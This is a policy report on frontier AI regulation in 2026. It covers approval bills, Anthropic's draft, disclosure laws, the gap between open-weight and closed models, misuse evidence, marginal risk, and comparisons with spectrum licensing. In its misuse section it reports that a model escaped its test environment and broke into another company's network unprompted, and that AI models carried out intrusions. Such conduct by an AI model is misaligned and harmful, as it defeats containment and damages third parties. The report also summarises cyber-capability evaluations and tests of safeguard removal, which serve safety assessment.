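Two of the bills use outside verifiers, which reflects a view of what government does well. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Verifiers may be able to hire experts faster than a government office can. But the developer usually hires the verifier and can look for a more lenient one, so the arrangement depends heavily on whether the regulator can remove verifiers who approve models too readily.

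### Who would need approval

A bill on frontier models has to define them, and most drafts start with the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in the training data. A model with one trillion such weights, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, would need roughly 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law uses that figure as its threshold. The original text of U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* also defines a frontier developer by training computation.

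A regulator can estimate this number before training starts, which makes it convenient for deciding who must report. It is a rougher guide to danger, because a developer can train a smaller model on a larger model's answers and stay below the threshold while keeping much of the larger model's ability.

Some drafts add a test of company size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. That threshold would have exempted university laboratories and most startups. It would also have exempted a well-funded new company that had trained a very capable model but had not yet sold anything. Investors can pay for a large training run long before a company has revenue, so a test based on spending would close this gap better than one based on revenue.

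### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

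Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these terms could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the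 model available.

Bullock objected that evaluators could certify themselves, which he expected would lead them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models, and it overrode state laws on frontier AI. Only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an administration could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked, and a judge who owes it no deference is a strong protection against that. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this fear explained the draft, saying that Anthropic worried more about how the government might treat Anthropic than about its ability to control everyone else. But court proceedings take time. The public loses little when a carrier refuses to pay an FCC fine until the government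 wins a trial, as it can, whereas a dangerous model could cause harm during the wait. A short emergency order followed by a full court hearing would protect both the company and the public better than either the draft or an unchecked power to block.

The word "imminent" can also make a threshold that sounds low hard to meet. Suppose experts think a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, 20 times the draft's figure, but a judge might well find that a 1 percent chance at some unknown date is not imminent.

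An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" the company had been promoting since June. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was not precise enough and would change.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter law a month later in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

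The wait would matter most if AI systems were doing much of the research. If a company took six months to build each generation of models and immediately used each one to help build the next, a delay of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. A company that relied mainly on human researchers would lose much less time.

Amodei's plan is closer to the SAFE draft than to the bill Anthropic circulated in October. Amodei's plan and the SAFE draft would both put evaluators inside the companies and let the government intervene before a model reaches the public.

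### How voluntary the current reviews are

The federal government already reviews frontier models under an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, yet Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

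These descriptions are compatible. A developer can legally decline a voluntary review, but the same government buys AI services, controls exports and decides whether to investigate companies, so the developer has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. The mobile carriers that paid their FCC fines before challenging them were in a similar position. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted, and Anthropic's competitors would have noticed.

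In December the administration's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to do so. The promise is one of several voluntary commitments signed in September, but a company that missed the deadline would have to explain why to the White House.

The reviews are therefore legally voluntary, though a company that depends on federal goodwill is probably much less free to refuse. Without a statute, a developer has no guaranteed time limit and no clear decision to appeal, and the public has no assurance that the reviews will continue under the next president. A foreign company, or a small one with no federal business, may feel little pressure to take part.

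### Laws that require disclosure

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's S.B. 53, signed in 2025, places its main duties on developers that exceed the law's computation threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

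A developer can follow these rules without anyone's approval. If its published plan is weak, the state cannot reject the plan and keep the model off the market. Disclosure works by exposing the company to criticism and by making it legally risky to break its promises.

The European Union's AI Act goes further but also does not require government approval. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

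The European system resembles a license in reverse, because the developer can release a model first and the Commission can order its withdrawal later. This works reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can shut it off within hours. After the release of open weights, the Commission could order the developer to take down its own files, but other people would keep their copies.

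### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing often argue that it benefits the companies that already dominate an industry. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Hazlett makes a similar argument about the Radio Act of 1927, which he thinks protected established broadcasters from new competitors.

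The cost of a review does not rise in proportion to a company's size. If preparing for one cost $20 million, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million one. An established company would also know the evaluators, and its methods might shape their idea of good practice.

Early broadcasting is only a partial comparison, because approving one AI model doesn't use up anything another developer needs. A high threshold also exempts companies that build small models or adapt existing ones. New entrants trying to reach the frontier are the most exposed to the cost of approval, and they already need very large sums for chips.

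The big developers' behavior only partly supports the objection. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025. Anthropic's October draft would have made it harder for the government to block any company's models, including those of Anthropic's smaller rivals. These companies seem to want protection from unpredictable officials at least as much as from competitors. Protection from officials is still a private interest, and Congress should read their drafts with that in mind.

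### Delay and the regulator's capacity

An approval rule also gives a slow agency control over a fast industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this problem in a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline for finishing the evaluation. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

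Suppose an agency could properly evaluate 10 models a year but received 15. If developers may proceed once a deadline passes, five models a year reach the public without a full review. If they must wait for approval, the backlog grows by five models a year, and after two years a new applicant waits a full year before its evaluation begins. The agency could clear the backlog with shorter evaluations, but then an approval would mean less. A deadline shifts the burden of the shortage of evaluators from developers to the public, but only adding evaluators can end the shortage.

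There are few frontier developers, so an agency would receive far fewer applications than the million a month that the FCC reported for CB licenses in 1977. But evaluating a model is far harder than reviewing a CB application, and the agency would compete for experts with the companies it examines. Delay can also reduce safety, for example if an old model with known faults stays in use while its replacement awaits approval. The FCC created a similar risk when it blocked new foreign-made routers and left older ones on sale. A sensible law would give safety fixes a faster route to approval than new models.

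Writing the rules would also take time. The institute notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported. If the SAFE standards took that long, the government would have little more than its emergency power in the meantime.

### Developers and models abroad

A US approval rule cannot stop a company in another country from training a model or publishing its weights. American developers could also move some work abroad. Congress faced the same problem with Brinkley's radio station in Mexico.

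The rule would still have considerable reach. A foreign company that wants to sell to Americans has offices, customers or bank accounts that a court can act against. Training a frontier model also takes many advanced chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide, and the United States already restricts exports of those chips. Relocating would be expensive for a developer whose staff and customers are mostly American.

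An approval requirement is weakest against foreign models that can be downloaded. Once a foreign developer posts a model's weights, people in the United States can run it without dealing with the developer. Congress could forbid federal agencies and large businesses to use unapproved models, and most would probably obey, but criminals would not. Requiring approval in the United States therefore limits the danger from American models, and it helps less as foreign open-weight models come closer to matching them. An international agreement would do more, as the Havana treaty did against interference on the AM band, but each country would need its own reason to keep it.

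### Would the SAFE draft end open-weight release?

Under the SAFE draft's terms, as Hashim and colleagues and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describe them, a developer could publish a model's weights after submitting the model for testing and meeting the standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocked the release. The measures they describe do not include a ban on publishing weights, but opponents claim the draft would end open-weight frontier models in the United States.

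The claim is more plausible as a prediction about the standards CAISI would write. An open-weight model could meet a standard that prohibited serious help with building a biological weapon, although evaluators should test it with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them. But no open-weight developer could meet a standard that required it to monitor use or update every copy of its model, as Nobel and colleagues argued about California's vetoed S.B. 1047.

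Hashim and colleagues read the draft's language on "meaningful human oversight" as a limit on automated AI research inside a company, rather than a duty to monitor how people use a model. A company can keep people in charge of its research whether or not it publishes the results.

Liability could discourage open release more than testing would. Someone might download a model, remove its safeguards and connect it to tools that let it act on the internet. If developers had to pay for harm caused by altered copies, which they can't monitor or control, many would stop publishing weights. The effect would be much smaller if the person who altered the model were liable instead. Congress could settle who is liable with a sentence or two in the final bill.

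The draft would therefore not end open-weight release outright, though it would let officials block particular open releases, and its liability rules could make others unattractive. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That requirement conflicts more directly with open release, because a developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine.

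### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, rather than to each model above a computation threshold. Bank regulators similarly supervise a large bank as a whole instead of approving each loan.

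Regulating the company as a whole has several advantages over approving models one at a time. A company cannot avoid the rules by training a model just below the threshold. Supervisors can examine how the company protects its research from theft and what it does with models it never releases. A university group that adapts an existing model is not covered, however capable that model is.

The SAFE draft already borrows from this approach by placing government evaluators inside companies and letting CAISI limit the pace of development. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, three months before he introduced a bill that relies on government approval. Regulators can combine the two methods by supervising a few companies continuously and requiring formal approval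 only for their riskiest models.

Company-based rules also have a gap. A small firm that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model would fall below any spending threshold, and so might a group that made a large open-weight model more dangerous through further training. Examiners inside a big developer can study a model before the company publishes its weights, but the people who later change and run copies may not work for any company the examiners supervise.

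## Open-weight releases and what followed from them

Developers kept publishing model weights without seeking permission while Congress debated bills that would require government approval of frontier models. As of December 2026, the newest large releases were Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Ergo from Amazon. Researchers have measured the capabilities of open-weight models far more thoroughly than how people use them.

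### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Ergo's weights came out on December 1, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's level.

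A model's lag grows by one day each day after its release. By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi had the highest score of any open-weight model, so Mistral Large 4 was at least 93 days behind.

The gap is smaller on some tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Ergo, by contrast, passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI.

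Other researchers have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over 2026 on its own index of many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. CAISI, the US testing office, downloaded a leading Chinese model and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

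Two of the estimates cover only hacking ability. They come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Barry.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |
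| Epoch AI | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters because a developer may have trained its model on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On the public test, which involved fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On the private test, which involved translating programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The two tests involve different work, so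 training on public questions may explain only part of why the gaps differ.

For 2026, four months is a reasonable middle estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on familiar tasks, but the lag is probably longer on unfamiliar ones. All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have had that model, or a stronger one, well before then.

### Adoption and cost

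Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI, surveyed software developers with the research firm SlashData. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models made it into products in real use 12 percentage points less often.

Mozilla blames this gap on poor tools for running open models rather than on the models themselves. Its survey partly supports that view. The most common complaint was the cost of computing (27 percent), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26 percent), while 17 percent said the models were not good enough.

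Mozilla also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. This sample overrepresents developers who compare models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run a model on their own machines, so it doesn't measure open models' share of all AI use.

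Price is a large part of the appeal. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

- Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.
- Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th as much.

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other providers. The comparison also leaves out tasks that the cheaper model failed. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly says that open models save customers a lot of money once they can do a task, but that many customers still pay for the best closed model because it can do more.

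Open models are cheap partly because any company with enough hardware can host them, and competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Few people could run the largest ones at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, so the model would need more than one server without further compression.

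### Modified versions and research

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay that argues for open release, reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many people thus used the freedom to change a model without asking its developer, but the figures do not indicate how many of the versions were useful or whether anyone but their makers used them.

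Some modified models do things that a closed service would do badly. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone and works without a signal. A company could sell a closed product that does the same, but it would build one only if it expected enough profit from cassava farming.

Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model or to test how further training changes it. AISI says some of its safety research depends on such access. Nobody appears to have produced a good count of the discoveries that open weights made possible, so this benefit is hard to compare with the others.

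Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI could install GLM-5.2 on government servers and check the claims of its developer, Z.ai. The company had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's private software test put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

Criminals have used open models, for example in the malware tool WormGPT, but the best-known intrusions carried out largely by AI involved closed models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in the fall of 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's own model, Claude, to do nearly all the work. In July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network without anyone telling it to. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US military,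 has a commercial interest in the threat, but other sources also describe these incidents.

Closed OpenAI models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defense, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and these helped to limit the damage.

The lack of well-documented attacks with open models is weak evidence that few have occurred. Anthropic could report the spying campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. When an attacker runs an open model privately, investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

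### What laboratory tests measure

The evidence on what open models could do if misused is much stronger. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

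Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot promised to release in late July, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April 2026. On this test, an open model was therefore less than four months behind the closed frontier, though it was much less reliable than the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

K3 did much worse at turning software flaws into attacks. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading closed models did in about 20. By October, open models had improved at related work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

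These results measure ability under favorable conditions. AISI's simulated company had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with a foothold inside the network. A real company might detect the attack early, or might be no better defended than the simulation.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous requests. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten requests to build a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence of whether they would help someone cause harm.

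Because people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, its underlying abilities matter more than how often it refuses.

### Marginal risk

To judge a release, it is not enough to count the harm people do with the model, because some of them would have done the same harm with other tools. The useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and ordinary software already allow:

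marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals would cause $500 million of damage next year with the tools they already have, and a new open model would raise the total to $540 million. The model's marginal risk is $40 million, even if criminals use it in attacks that cause $200 million of damage, because they would have carried out most of those attacks anyway. If defenders also used the model to prevent $50 million of other damage, the release would reduce harm overall.

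Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk and found that existing research was too thin to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. The AI Frontiers essay of August 2025 was more confident. It found little evidence that open models were adding materially to catastrophic risk and said even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage.

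That last claim no longer holds for hacking. The spying campaign became public a few months later, and AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. It is still unclear what open models add, and the answer depends heavily on what they are compared with.

The marginal risk of an open release includes the attacks that a closed model's developer would have noticed and stopped. It also depends on how defenders use the time before open models catch up. If a company uses a closed model to find and repair its weak points, an equally capable open model released four months later is less dangerous to that company.

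Comparing each release only with the last one can also hide a large total increase in risk. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash was already better at exploiting software flaws than the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released, so Moonshot could fairly argue that its release added little risk. But if every developer uses the newest open model as its baseline, each can add a small amount of risk without any of them being accountable for the total.

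### What a developer can do before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer's best chance to reduce the danger is before release. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the older Kimi K3.

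The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A company deciding whether to worry about the new model should pay more attention to the rise in success rate from K3's 33 percent to 81 percent than to the fall from 90.5 percent.

The timing of the removal may have limited its effect. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably removed the material only from that later training, leaving whatever the base model had already learned about hacking.

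For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from the start on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The filtered models knew little about the subject and performed normally on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose safeguards came from later training.

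The method has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The experiment also used models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, because a developer can remove specialized facts about pathogens without making a model worse at most jobs, but the skill of finding flaws in programs is also useful to programmers who want to fix them.

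Developers can also test how dangerous a model might become after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in over five years. OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-funded attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even after this training, the model performed worse than o3, an older closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open models.

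OpenAI's test suits an open model better than counting refusals does, whereas CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place. OpenAI's result still depends on how good its attempt was, and later training methods might draw more capability from the same model. Using a closed frontier model such as o3 for comparison also sets a standard that rises as the frontier advances, so an open model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier is dangerous enough.

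A short delay before publishing a model's weights can give others time to test it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on July 23. They could not make Moonshot change its plans, and a week was only long enough for preliminary tests. But their assessment shows that independent testing before an open release is practical, even when the developer is in another country.

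### From monitoring to talk of a ban

In July 2024 the NTIA, which manages federal use of the airwaves, advised the US government not to restrict open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, judged the evidence of marginal risk too weak to justify limits at that point. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew.

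The lag between open and closed models has changed less since then than the debate suggests. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B a week before the NTIA's report, and Raschka puts that model 71 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. However, AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

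The bigger change is in what a model a few months behind the frontier can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. If open models keep their recent pace, one may do the same during 2027. The government, through CAISI, can also now do much of the monitoring the NTIA wanted. CAISI's tests have found growing ability but cannot show how much harm open models have added, so they strengthen the case for limits but do not settle it.

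Llama was American, but most of the capable open models are now Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, but Anthropic did not, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

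### American companies and Chinese weights

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives.

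The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends requests to a service in China, the operator can read them, but if it runs the weights on its own servers, it need not send any data to the developer. The model could still give biased answers or write unsafe code. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A company can test for such behavior but can't be sure of finding all of it.

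Depending on a model's weights is different from depending on a service. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing new models, American companies could keep using the ones they had, though these would slowly fall behind. The chairs' warning about how long removal would take is more persuasive for companies that have modified the models, because they would have to repeat that work on a new one.

A rule for federal contractors is easier to enforce than a general ban, because nobody needs approval to download a model. The government could block new foreign-made routers by withholding the approval they require.

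American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

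Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason they have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, better protection of American services would slow the progress of Chinese models. A ban on downloading Chinese models would not address the cause, because a company can distill a closed model by sending it many questions.

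### A safe harbor for American releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a different response in October 2026. American AI companies want to cooperate against threats such as distillation, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. The companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor, a rule that would protect such cooperation from lawsuits. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate cooperation.

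In return, the institute would require any company that used the safe harbor to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, which makes it hard to plan a product around them. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete on price, which the institute sees as the main advantage of the Chinese models.

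Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to the first half of the bargain, calling the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An agreement to share information about attacks could also become a way to share prices or release dates. An exemption limited to security threats would therefore be easier to defend.

The second half depends on whether the companies want the exemption enough to give away models they could sell. A company that could manage without the exemption would keep its weights private.

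The schedule would also be hard to set. A long delay would protect the company's sales and give defenders more time to prepare, but the released model would compete poorly with Chinese ones that trail the frontier by about three months. A short delay would make the model more attractive, but its risk evaluation would be more likely to find a serious problem. If a model failed the evaluation, the company would have to miss the schedule or publish a weaker version, so developers could not fully rely on the promised dates. The plan would probably work best for models somewhat behind the frontier, which are good enough for most commercial work and whose risks evaluators have had time to study.

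## Where AI models resemble the airwaves and where they do not

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, wrote the fullest direct comparison of spectrum licensing and AI licensing in a 2024 Brookings essay, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*. He was responding to Sam Altman's call for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, and he supported creating the agency but opposed having it issue licenses.

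### Wheeler's case against AI licenses

A license keeps out everyone who lacks one, and it lets the government set conditions for those who have one. Wheeler thinks the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses, did much better at keeping people out than at setting conditions. Broadcasters originally had to serve goals such as fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop these duties. Licensees also grew rich enough to influence policy. Wheeler concludes that spectrum licenses reduced competition, slowed innovation and enriched incumbents, and he expects AI licenses to do the same.

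Wheeler's account fits the early cellular market, when two carriers shared each city, but it fits less well by the late 1990s, when most Americans lived in markets with at least five carriers. The three million licenses he cites also include those of amateur operators, who gained no monopoly profits. Approval of AI models would not grant exclusive rights either, and Wheeler himself writes that AI algorithms are "not a scarce commodity like the airwaves". The cost of getting approval could still favor large companies.

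He next argues that people would get around the rules. While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate station made up of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He expects open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy, and cites a leaked Google email about how much one person could now do in an evening on a "beefy laptop".

The email's claim holds for adapting a small model. But nobody can train a frontier model on a laptop, and the largest open models need more than one server to run. A pirate broadcaster can build a station from cheap parts, whereas a pirate AI user depends on a developer that has published its model's weights. Requiring approval before release could therefore cut off the supply of weights from any developer the law can reach.

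Once weights are public, restrictions on a model are harder to enforce than the ban on pirate radio. FCC vehicles can find a pirate station because it has to transmit, but a model on a private server sends out no such signal. Wheeler also described open models as smaller and less powerful than closed ones, but by December 2026 the best open model was only about three months behind closed models.

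Wheeler would rather regulate effects. His favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that giggled when a child touched it. Its electronics gave off a weak radio signal, which had to meet FCC standards, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy. Wheeler wants a new agency to work with industry and civil society on similar standards for how all AI systems behave. He adds that fraud and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI.

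The toy's maker had to meet the standard before selling it, so the toy is a poor example of an alternative to prior approval. It more closely resembles the AI bills, which propose a check before release with no cap on how many products can pass. The check worked because engineers could measure the signal from one toy and expect nearly the same from every other toy of the same design. But an AI model's behavior depends on what people ask of it, and Wheeler concedes that standards are hard to write for abilities nobody can yet describe.

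### Why Lessig backed California's bill

Lawrence Lessig argued in 2001 that inventors should be able to use the airwaves without an owner's permission. In 2024, he and three prominent computer scientists signed a letter to California's leaders supporting S.B. 1047, as TIME reported at the time. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it had no licensing regime and that companies would not need the government's permission to train or deploy a model.

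Lessig (2024) gave his reasons for supporting an AI safety bill in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune. Their developers would have to write and follow safety protocols to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Most said they already had such protocols, but Lessig noted that whistleblowers had accused some of breaking them. The bill would protect whistleblowers and eventually require outside audits.

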